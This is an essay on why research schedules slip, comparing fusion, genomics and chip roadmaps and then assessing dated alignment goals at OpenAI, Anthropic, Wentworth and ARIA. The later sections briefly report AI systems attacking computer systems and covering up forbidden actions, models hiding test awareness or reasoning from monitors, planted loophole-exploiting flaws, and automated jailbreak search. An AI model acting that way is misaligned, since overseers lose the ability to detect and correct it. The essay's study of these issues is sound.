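A plant that sells electricity needs a gain of 30 to 100, according to *Driver at 10 MJ and 1 shot/30min for inertial confinement fusion* (2024), a proposal for a larger laser. That is 7 to 24 times NIF's record, and the paper says it would be hard for NIF to reach.

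In 2010, before the first ignition attempt, Livermore was already promoting a plan called LIFE for a demonstration reactor in the 2020s and a commercial one in the 2030s. Nuclear News called that schedule untenable after the ignition campaign failed. The facility has since achieved ignition, which removed one objection, but such a reactor would also have to fire about ten times a second, using about 860,000 targets a day. The ignition campaign used 210 targets in about three years, and at its end technicians still needed four days to grow a good layer of frozen fuel in one capsule.

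## Which features separated schedules that held from schedules that slipped

Funding doesn't explain why the laser ignition campaign finished late and the Human Genome Project finished early, though people often blame late research on a lack of money. The laser campaign had its funding and a laser that worked, yet ignition took almost three times as long as planned. The Human Genome Project finished early despite being short of money in its early years.

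Eight features could plausibly separate the schedules that held from the rest:

- Working method: someone could already produce the result, or a small version of it, even if slowly or at great cost.
- Goal tracked: the planners tracked the goal itself and not a proxy measure.
- Repeated units: the work consisted of many similar pieces, and each piece was useful once it was done.
- Short trials: researchers could try a change and see the result within weeks.
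- Funding: the money arrived roughly as planned.
- Pressure: a competitor or a paying customer wanted the result soon.
- Revision: the planners updated the plan regularly.
- Control: the programme could reach its end point without relying on outsiders such as doctors, regulators or other governments.

As far as possible, the table scores each plan as it stood on the date in brackets. The columns for whether the money arrived and whether managers kept revising the plan use what happened later, because nobody could have known either on that date. A dash means there is no clear funding plan to compare with.

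| Plan | Slip ratio | Working method | Goal tracked | Repeated units | Short trials | Funding | Pressure | Revision | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome sequence (1990) | 0.8 | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | later | yes | yes |
| Chip feature sizes (1992) | 0.8–0.9 | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $1,000 genome (2004) | 1.2–1.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | no | yes |
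| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography (2011) | 2.0 for processors | yes | yes | no | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ITER's first operation (2006) | at least 2.0 | yes | no | partly | no | yes | no | partly | no |
| Demonstration fusion reactor (1976) | at least 2.3 | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Laser ignition (2005) | 2.8 | no | yes | no | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Genomic medicine (1999) | mostly missed | no | no | no | no | – | partly | no | no |

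Some of these scores are debatable. ITER gets a "yes" for a working method because the milestone is its first operation, and physicists had run tokamaks for decades. If the milestone were a fusion gain of 10, the score would be "no". Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography also gets a "yes", because the light sources of 2011 were already bright enough for about five wafers an hour. Chip feature size gets only a "partly" for tracking the goal, since chipmakers' real goal was cheaper transistors.

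### Counterexamples

A programme needs enough money to build its machines, which the 1976 fusion plan never got, but above that minimum, budget size was a poor predictor of whether these schedules held. The genome project finished early despite its funding shortfall, and ITER slipped even as its members agreed to pay more. Fusion planners still can't count on the money. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026) opens with a disclaimer that it does not commit the department to specific funding levels.

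Pressure from customers didn't keep EUV on time either. The largest chipmakers wanted it and could afford it, but nobody knew how to make a bright enough light source. The genome centres had no competitor for their first eight years, and when Celera appeared, they could respond by buying more sequencing machines. Competition seems to speed up work that people already know how to expand.

Regular revision doesn't by itself separate the schedules that held from those that slipped. The genome project and the chip roadmaps both revised their plans regularly, but EUV lithography slipped while chip feature sizes held, even though both were in the same roadmap and were revised on the same schedule. Revising a plan makes its dates more accurate mainly because less time is left to predict, and doesn't make the original date any more accurate.

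Tracking a goal directly doesn't predict whether a project will meet its schedule. Livermore's managers tracked fusion gain, which was what they wanted, and missed their date by more than a decade. Chipmakers tracked a measure that captured only part of their goal and were early. The choice of measure does affect whether meeting the date is worth anything. For example, sequencing costs fell roughly on schedule, but most patients' care did not change.

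The programmes behind ignition, EUV and the 1976 reactor controlled their end points and still slipped. Such control may be necessary to hold a schedule, since ITER and genomic medicine lacked it and also slipped, but two cases are weak evidence.

The ignition campaign is the one clear exception to the pattern that schedules with short trials held. It used 210 targets in about three years, or about one every five days, and failed. Quick trials did help Livermore's physicists succeed later.

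Every plan in the table that held had a working method and short trials. EUV and ITER also had working methods, but their schedules slipped.

Repeated units is the only feature with no counterexample in the table. All three plans with a clear "yes" finished early or moderately late, and the other five took at least twice as long as planned or mostly failed. This result depends heavily on how repeated units are defined. An EUV source repeats the same step, hitting 50,000 tin droplets a second, but a factory can't use the machine until the light source, mirrors and masks all work together. ITER's nine sectors are similar to one another, but eight of them can't hold a plasma.

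### Comparisons within one programme

Different programmes differ in too many ways at once. It helps to compare results that shared the same managers, budget and customers.

The genome project finished about nine-tenths of human DNA early, but most of the rest took until 2022. The lack of a working method for the later part can explain this difference, but funding, competition and management can't, because they were the same for both parts.

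Chip features shrank ahead of the 1992 roadmap's schedule, while transistors with more than one gate had a slip ratio of 1.7 and 450 mm wafers never reached production. All three efforts had the same roadmap committee and largely the same customers. Shrinking features in the 1990s mostly meant refining a process that factories already used. The new transistors needed a new structure, and the larger wafers needed new machines that suppliers had little reason to build.

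Clock speed doesn't fit this explanation well. In 2001 chipmakers had short trials, eager customers, decades of steady progress and a working method for raising clock speeds, but heat still ended the trend within a few years. A working method is a good basis for a schedule only up to the method's limits, which planners can't always see in advance.

### What eight cases can show

Three features pass these tests reasonably well: a method that already worked, repeated units, and short trials. They tend to occur together because small repeated units are usually quick to test, so eight cases can't show which matters most.

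A feature that fits all eight cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it could fit by chance. If the scores were coin tosses, any one feature would have a 1 in 256 chance of scoring "yes" for the three best plans and "no" for the other five. With eight features, the chance that at least one fits is about 3 percent. But people have proposed many more explanations for why projects slip, and with 50 candidates the chance rises to 18 percent. If two of the eight scores for each feature could also reasonably go either way, it rises to 54 percent.

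The eight cases aren't independent, either, because they come from only three fields (three from fusion, three from genomics and two from chips). Anyone who scores the features today also knows which schedules slipped, and that can influence the scores. Someone scoring EUV now could easily call it one indivisible machine, whereas a hopeful engineer in 2011 might have described it as the same printing process with a shorter wavelength.

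The Moon landing is a famous exception to this pattern. In 1961 President Kennedy set a deadline of the end of the decade, and NASA landed people on the Moon in July 1969. Nobody had a working method in 1961, and the astronauts could not land until the rocket, spacecraft and lander all worked together. But NASA had a rival, a huge budget and well-understood physics. Perhaps these can make up for the missing features, but one more case can't settle that.

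### Large samples of construction projects

At least one of the features, repeated units, can be tested on larger samples. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compared 11,011 projects of 23 types. For each project, it divided the actual cost by the estimate at the final decision to build, after removing inflation. The table shows eight of the types.

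| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the best types of project are modular, meaning that builders assemble them from standard units such as solar cells. They class solar power, electricity transmission, wind power and pipelines as modular and group everything else separately. The modular projects went 12 percent over budget on average, and the others 54 percent.

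The groups differ even more in their worst cases. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a curve in which the share of projects above a given cost ratio *x* falls as *x*^(−α). They found α = 2.63 for modular projects and 0.97 for the rest. About one in six (2^(−2.63)) modular projects that pass some high ratio also pass twice that ratio, compared with about half of the others. When α is below 1, the curve has no finite average, so the average overrun of past projects is a poor guide to the next one.

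This test is weaker than its sample size suggests. Flyvbjerg and colleagues ranked the 23 types by overrun, noticed that the best ones looked modular, and then labelled the top four as modular, so the modular group was certain to have lower overruns than the rest. The dividing line falls between pipelines at 14 percent and roads at 15 percent, and pipelines make up 71 percent of the modular group. Information technology makes up more than half of the other group, and without it that group's average overrun drops from 54 to 33 percent. The pattern may well be real, but these data can't independently confirm it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues ask others to replicate it and to find a way to measure modularity.

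The average cost overrun can also be misleading for software projects, the type on the list closest to AI development. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) reports that the typical project finishes close to its budget, while a small share go enormously over. It attributes these large overruns to connected components, where a problem in one causes problems in many others.

Cost overruns are only indirect evidence of delays, but a Boston University study led by Benjamin Sovacool measured both in 662 energy projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024. On average, the projects cost 40 percent more than planned and finished nearly two years late, according to CFO Brew's *Energy infrastructure is taking too long and is too expensive* (2025). Nuclear plants cost about twice their budgets, while solar projects usually finished early or under budget.

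Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, made a fairer test because they measured the size of each technology's units directly instead of judging it from the results. Technologies with smaller units had higher learning rates, meaning that their costs fell by a larger percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Unit size explained 33 percent of the variation in learning rates. Across 350 electricity projects, cost overruns tended to grow with project size for hydroelectric, nuclear and thermal plants, but to shrink for wind and solar farms. A large solar farm is many copies of a small one, so its builders get more practice.

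Two-thirds of the variation in learning rates remains unexplained, and Wilson and colleagues did not control for other differences between the technologies. Cars are one of their exceptions: they are fairly small units, yet they spread slowly because they needed roads and changes in how people lived. Genomic medicine was similar, in that the cheap, repeatable part was only a fraction of the work. Some goals also have no small-unit version, and Wilson and colleagues give long-haul flights as an example.

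### Why connected parts slow progress

A mathematical model suggests why repeated units might help. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) treats a technology as a set of components, each with a cost. At every step, an inventor picks one component at random and tries a change. This alters the costs of that component and the ones connected to it, *d* components in all. The inventor keeps the change only if the total cost of these *d* components falls.

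After many attempts, *t*, the total cost falls as

cost ∝ *t*^(−1/(γ*d*)),

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ = 1 and the components are independent (*d* = 1), halving the cost takes twice as many attempts as the inventor has already made in total. If each change affects four components, it takes 16 times as many. All the affected costs have to come out well together, and this becomes less likely as they get lower.

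In this model, the long-run rate depends only on the connections between components, not on how many there are. This fits the genome project, which had billions of bases to read but could sequence one fragment without disturbing the others. It also fits laser ignition, where improving one property of the implosion often made another worse.

In real designs, some components are connected to many others and some to only a few. McNerney and colleagues find that the most connected components can become bottlenecks, which improve rarely but sometimes by a lot. Progress then comes in jumps separated by long stalls, so even someone who knows the average rate can't predict when the next jump will come. Progress toward ignition was a little like this, with a sudden jump in August 2021.

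McNerney and colleagues checked their model's formulas against simulations and proposed ways to test them on real technologies, but did not carry out those tests. In the model, an inventor also tries changes at random, whereas engineers understand much of what they are doing. The ignition campaign shows that this understanding can fail, though, and people then have to rely more on trial and error.

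Wind power offers some evidence for bottlenecks. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) breaks down the costs of solar and wind power using about 20,000 data points. The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 12 percent a year since 1990, and so have the costs of installation and other equipment. Wind turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that larger turbines are harder to install, which cancels out the savings from builders' experience, while solar panels have stayed about the same size. If these trends continue, wind power will approach a minimum of about $35 per megawatt-hour however cheap turbines get, which a forecast based on turbine prices alone would miss.

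Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich recently applied the same reasoning to fusion, estimating learning rates for plants from their size, complexity and need for customisation. According to IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, they expect costs to fall by 2 to 8 percent per doubling of capacity, whereas earlier projections assumed 8 to 20 percent. After ten doublings, a learning rate of 5 percent leaves about 60 percent of the original cost, and a rate of 15 percent leaves about 20 percent. Their estimate is a forecast based on the pattern, so it isn't further evidence that the pattern holds. Costs may fall faster for some parts of a plant than for the whole. The *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) lets users apply learning curves separately to parts such as magnet modules, which manufacturers could make repeatedly.

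### Setting dates from trends

Another advantage of a working method is that planners can measure how fast it is improving. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well such measurements can predict future costs. The study collected 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, then used six formulas to forecast costs after a given past date from only the data before it.

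Wright's law, which says that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, did best. A general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did nearly as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows as e^(*gt*) and cost falls as production^(−*w*), then cost falls as e^(−*gwt*), which is Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and Baumgärtner and Farmer still consider the choice an open question.

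If progress depends on effort, as in Wright's law, rather than on time, as in Moore's law, a roadmap date based on past trends assumes that production will keep growing as fast as before. The chip industry's experience fits Wright's law better, since the industry needed many more researchers to keep up the same pace.

Nagy and colleagues also estimated how quickly forecast errors grow. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Forecasting ten years further ahead increased the likely error from a factor of two to a factor of about five.

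Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out where such errors come from. In their simplest model, the logarithm of the cost falls at a steady rate, plus a random shock of typical size *K* each year. If a forecaster estimates the rate from *m* yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error is about

*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*).

The first term comes from future shocks, which nobody can avoid, and the second from not knowing the true rate. For a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the bracket is 10 + 20 = 30, so two-thirds of the variance comes from the short record. With 20 yearly changes, the bracket is 10 + 5 = 15.

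Dividing the typical error by the rate of improvement expresses the error in years. The table shows the results for a ten-year forecast based on ten yearly changes, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates for each technology.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Typical error in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 2 years |
| Memory chips | 36% | 4 years |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 4 years |
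| Solar panels | 10% | 7 years |

By this rough measure, reaching a chip generation two years early and reaching the $1,000 genome two to five years late are both ordinary results, so neither is strong evidence of whether the planners were skilful. The true errors are probably larger, because Farmer and Lafond found that a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. A version of the model that allows for this predicted the size of the errors well across 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. In forecasts of more than about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

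These results apply only to technologies that were already on sale and getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A planner doesn't know in advance which group a new technology will join. Fusion power could not have been in the sample, since nobody has ever sold any. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reviews the poor record of the breakthrough technologies chosen by MIT's *Technology Review* and recommends watching rates of improvement. That is good advice for DNA sequencing, but in 2005 nobody could have measured how fast laser fusion was approaching ignition, because the laser wasn't finished.

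### The planning fallacy and reference classes

When there is no trend to measure, planners usually estimate how long each step will take and add up the estimates. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who plan this way are too optimistic, even when they know that similar projects ran late, a tendency known as the planning fallacy. Planners focus on the details of their own project, which Kahneman called the inside view, and leave out problems they can't yet imagine.

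*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) retells Kahneman's own example. His team estimated that writing a school curriculum would take 18 to 30 months. The team's curriculum expert was then asked how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. It finished eight years later, a slip ratio of at least 3.2. The expert had known the relevant facts but had not used them in his own estimate.

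Reference-class forecasting uses the results of past projects to predict those of a new one. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) describes three steps. The forecaster chooses a set of similar past projects (the reference class), finds how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The forecaster may then adjust the result, but only with strong evidence that the project is better or worse than the others, because adjustments can bring back the original optimism.

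*Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) cites research in which people's forecasts became significantly more accurate after they were asked simple questions about similar cases. Experience alone doesn't seem to improve forecasts enough. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports that nine out of ten of 258 transport projects ran over budget, and that estimates had not improved over 70 years. A later analysis, *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), found that overruns had fallen over time for rail, risen for dams and shown no clear trend for six other types of project.

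Some low estimates are deliberate. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) distinguishes the planning fallacy, an honest error, from misrepresentation, in which promoters choose low numbers to win approval. Comparing a project with a reference class of similar projects can expose both, but a promoter who wants a low number has little reason to make the comparison.

Choosing the class is the hard part, and estimates vary even for a well-studied class. The average overrun for rail projects was 45 percent in the early data. *Geographical Variation in Project Cost Performance* (2013) found a lower average, 34 percent, using a larger set of 806 transport projects, partly because regions with large overruns made up less of that set. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' newest data, the average is 39 percent. Research programmes are far less alike than railways, and there are far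 fewer of them.

The forecast for SPARC, the Commonwealth Fusion Systems tokamak, depends heavily on which past plans it is compared with. In 2021 the company allowed four years, until 2025, to reach a gain above 1. Seven of the eight plans in the first table have slip ratios, and their median of 2.0 would move that date to 2029, but these are famous cases rather than a random sample. The earlier studies of US defence programmes found ratios from 1 to just over 2, which gives dates from 2025 to about 2029. Comparing SPARC with plans like those for the genome sequence and chip features would have made 2025 look realistic.

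The features are most useful for choosing between these classes. SPARC's coils are repeated units, and the company tested them before finishing the machine, both of which count in its favour. But its plasma is untested, and the coils are of little use until the whole tokamak works. SPARC is therefore closer to EUV and ITER than to the genome project, which makes 2029 a more reasonable forecast than the company's current date of 2027. SPARC's large margin on the physics is a good argument for a date in between.

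## Alignment research programmes that set dates

Few alignment researchers have published dates, too few to build a reference class like those for railways or power plants. In 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core of the alignment problem, but it disbanded the team working on it after ten months. Anthropic has a goal for 2027, which may still have a year to run. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, privately estimated that his plan would take eight years and later published the estimate. Most of the goals that have come due are small ones that Anthropic set itself in 2026. It met most of those, but only partly met the one about alignment.

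### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people.

Companies were then aligning their models largely through human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This stops working once people can't tell which answers are good. The team wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human and have it help solve the rest of the problem, according to the introduction to AXRP's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

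OpenAI described three steps towards this automated researcher:

- train it, with other AI systems helping people to judge work they can't check alone
- validate it, by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model
- stress-test the whole process, by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the methods catch them

At the launch, OpenAI set a final deadline but no dates for the steps leading to it, though it said it would share more of its roadmap later. An outsider therefore could not have told in 2024 or 2025 whether the work was on schedule.

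OpenAI defined success better than one might expect. In a footnote, it said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. That leaves the verdict to outsiders, although OpenAI did not say which ones or how many. The test is still clear enough to show that nobody had passed it by November 2025. That month, Evan Hubinger (2025), who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that current models were "pretty well aligned" but that he was very worried about future ones. He thanks Leike, among others, for comments.

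OpenAI also promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Leike called this the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research until then, as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports. The promise covered only what OpenAI had already secured, so if its computing power grew tenfold by 2027, the team's share would fall to 2 percent. The wording also doesn't make clear whether the team would get a fifth of the 2023 supply every year or a fifth in total, which is 5 percent a year.

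OpenAI apparently never gave the team the computing power it had promised, according to about six people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Fortune (2024). By then the team no longer existed. Sutskever and Leike had resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI had moved the remaining researchers into other groups. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work but left in August for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined.

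The July 2027 deadline is still seven months away, but a slip ratio for it would mean little. The team worked for ten of its 48 months, apparently without the resources its plan depended on, so its record is poor evidence of whether alignment research can keep to a schedule, though it is better evidence of how reliable promises of resources are. OpenAI had promised computing power it already had, whereas the US fusion planners of 1976 needed Congress to approve new money every year.

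### Anthropic's 2027 goal for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside an AI model, which computes with long lists of numbers that nobody designed to be readable. In April 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's goal was to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

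In the same essay, Dario Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. He compared this result to an MRI scan. The company's goal, which sounds similar, is set for three to eight years earlier. If the two results are the same, he was in effect forecasting a slip ratio between 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 and 10 ÷ 2 = 5, but he may have had something more demanding in mind for the MRI. He also wanted the earlier date because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. The 2027 goal is therefore best read as a target, set by when people would need the result.

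The method was still far from complete in 2025. Most neurons in a language model respond to a mix of unrelated concepts, because the model stores more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers had learned to find combinations of neurons that each match one concept, and had identified more than 30 million of these "features" in a mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case they had found about 3 percent.

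Researchers had also begun to trace how features affect one another. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which helps activate the one for Austin. Researchers had traced only a few of these circuits, mostly by hand, and expected to find millions.

Amodei's most relevant evidence was an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools effectively.

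Amodei's essay doesn't specify a test for Anthropic's goal of detecting most of a model's problems. Measuring the share detected requires knowing how many problems there are, which nobody knows for a real model. Researchers can instead plant known flaws in a model and count how many the tools find, though flaws that arise by themselves may be harder to find. Anthropic could have made the goal testable by stating how many planted flaws the tools must find and how many false alarms they may raise.

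### Less understanding, more detection

Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long tried to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

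Part of the reason is demand. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. The other methods may also be getting weaker. Companies monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, but Jack Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing anything down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The scope of "most model problems" therefore keeps changing, since 2027 models can hide more than 2025 models could.

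Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where experiments can measure progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses an example from Anthropic. Researchers there were studying whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, and simply adjusting its activations worked better than more complex methods.

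Both teams gave up a more ambitious aim, but this could make the 2027 goal easier to reach, because that goal requires detection, not full understanding. The best sign of this is a method from May 2026, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). It trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction indicates that the description contains more information about the activation.

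Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents using the method did better than those using other methods. The training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a well-written description can still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods.

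Finding some hidden problems is much easier than reliably finding most of them. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, which was prompted by Amodei's essay, challenges the common argument that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Its author used to accept that argument.

"By 2027" could mean by the start of the year or by the end of it. If it means the start, Anthropic has less than a month left, and Lindsey still writes that it is urgent to improve and evaluate tools that monitor a model's activations. If it means the end, some of the team's medium-term work will still come too late, because 18 months from December 2026 is June 2028. Reliable detection of most problems by the end of 2027 looks unlikely. But the goal is vague enough that Anthropic could declare it met, and an outsider would struggle to show otherwise.

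### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Anthropic has also published something much closer to a milestone roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) has listed safety goals with dates since February 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of old goals beside their outcomes, so they can be judged against their first dates. The table shows four goals, with ratios calculated in days.

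| Goal | Set | First due date | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report on data retention | 19 February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | finished 29 March | 0.9 |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 19 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | finished 6 October 2026 | 0.7 |
| First phase of a high-security prototype | 2 April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | "broadly achieved", 30 September | 4.2 |
| Alignment assessments and training checks | 19 February 2026 | 1 October 2026 | partly met, then retired | none |

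Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. Its goal was an automated system at least as good at finding them as all of those outsiders together. Anthropic compared the system with the outsiders on eight questions and three generations of safeguards. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations. It took one or two days on each, while the humans had weeks or months. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence beforehand that it would meet the goal, because this was a research problem.

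The comparison covered only biological weapons, though the goal also included chemical ones. Anthropic also assessed its own work, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without its data.

The prototype has the worst ratio in the table because Anthropic moved the project's people and money to more urgent security work in May and changed the date to 30 September. The project met the new date.

The alignment goal was the hardest to define. Anthropic promised to check its training data against Claude's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave. It also promised to assess each important new model, using interpretability to learn something the model's behaviour alone would not reveal, and to test its own alignment arguments thoroughly. It had moderate confidence in the training-data check and the interpretability, and high confidence in the rest of the assessments, including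 the testing.

Anthropic did better on interpretability than on testing. All of its recent reports on new models include interpretability evidence, which revealed hidden test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, for example. Anthropic admits that it tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also ran the check on training data, but stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which is a sensible reason if those reviews are good.

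Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October while it considered which goals work best for alignment. It kept a commitment to publish changes to the constitution within 90 days of releasing models trained on them. Its security, misuse and policy goals still have target dates, but the alignment part of the roadmap has none.

### John Wentworth's plan

Wentworth has reported on his progress every year since 2021, so his plan has the longest record of the programmes here. The first step in *The Plan* (2021) is to sort out basic confusions about agency, meaning what it is for something to have goals and act on them. The second is to build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. He gave himself better than a 50 percent chance of succeeding before AI became capable enough to kill everyone, which he thought was perhaps 10 to 15 years away.

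Wentworth published more precise numbers a year later in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022). He had privately expected the work to take about eight years, three for the theory and five to put it into practice. His public odds were lower than that estimate implied because he had allowed for the planning fallacy. In 2022 he thought seven years remained, so his drift rate was (7 − 8) ÷ 1 = −1 and his expected completion date stayed at about 2029.

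He based that number on his gut feeling about progress, and he had missed the one concrete milestone he reported. Much of his work concerns natural abstractions, high-level concepts that many different minds would form independently because of how the world is structured. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for computing them in simulated environments by mid-2022, but this "basically didn't happen". An attempt failed in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, though a more limited version worked well in an image-generating AI model.

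Wentworth found that theory had progressed faster than expected and practice slower, and noted that this pattern can be a sign of theory losing touch with reality. The main resource was his own time, and he had spent less of it on research than planned. He had accepted nearly every conference invitation in the first half of the year and had also trained new researchers.

Wentworth's estimate of how long his plan would take clearly got worse after 2022. The steps in *The Plan: 2023 Version* (2023) are to understand agency and abstraction well enough for interpretability to work robustly, look for a good goal among an AI's internal concepts, and redirect the AI towards it. A commenter on *The Plan 2025 Update* (2025) quotes Wentworth's 2024 estimate that he and his collaborator David Lorell would need to be three to four times as productive to feel on track. The commenter thought this assumed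 that very capable AI was about ten years away. If so, the work would have taken 30 to 40 years at the 2024 pace, compared with the seven Wentworth expected in 2022. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

Some readers doubt that the theory is advancing at all. The same commenter, who had not followed the work closely since summer 2024, thinks Wentworth generalises too quickly from a few examples. Another says the progress amounts to understanding some very simple cases slightly better.

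In 2022 Wentworth gave a 40 percent chance that within one to two years the alignment field would be working mainly on decoding the internal language of AI models. This doesn't seem to have happened, since DeepMind's interpretability team was moving away from reverse-engineering by 2025. Because he gave it only a 40 percent chance, a miss would be weak evidence about his judgement.

His other, more important forecast was made in 2021 and should have come true by about now. He predicted that within five years the field would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having "a general roadmap and toolset". He set no test for this, but it would be hard to argue that it has happened when Anthropic has just withdrawn its dated alignment goal to think about what its goals should be.

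In 2022 Wentworth considered it nearly useless to translate a model's internals into ordinary language without some mathematical structure behind the words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since done roughly that, and it helped find real problems. It may still not produce the description Wentworth needs, one precise enough to change an AI's goals safely.

### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research for the British government, began its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million and three technical areas. Researchers in the first area were to develop mathematical languages for describing a system and what it must never do. Those in the second were to use AI to find solutions and prove that the solutions meet those requirements, and those in the third were to try the approach on practical problems.

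A large advantage of this design over the other programmes is that anyone with the right software can check a proof, so outsiders would not have to trust the researchers' own verdict. But a proof covers only the mathematical description, so people would still have to judge whether that description matches the world.

### Reasons not to give a date

Wentworth's account of the field in 2021 contains probably the best reason for not setting dates, which is that researchers who don't yet know what questions to ask can't list the steps to an answer, let alone say when they will finish each one. He also chooses problems that would block many different plans, so that the work stays useful when the plan changes. He treats a plan as a prediction about what will happen rather than something to stick to.

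The difficulty of the whole problem is uncertain too. Hubinger reproduces a graph by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, showing three distributions of how hard AI safety might be. Anyone who doesn't know whether a problem is easy or nearly impossible can't honestly give a single year for solving it.

Anthropic has a more practical objection, that a deadline doesn't always help. After finishing its report on data retention, it decided against setting another dated goal because existing internal processes would keep the work moving. That makes sense for managing its staff, but the public loses a way to check on their work.

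Uncertainty is a stronger reason to avoid single dates than to avoid forecasts. Wentworth attached a probability to his prediction about the field, and Anthropic published how confident it was of meeting its goals. Because Anthropic did so, readers can now see that it was too confident about testing its alignment arguments and not confident enough about finding jailbreaks.

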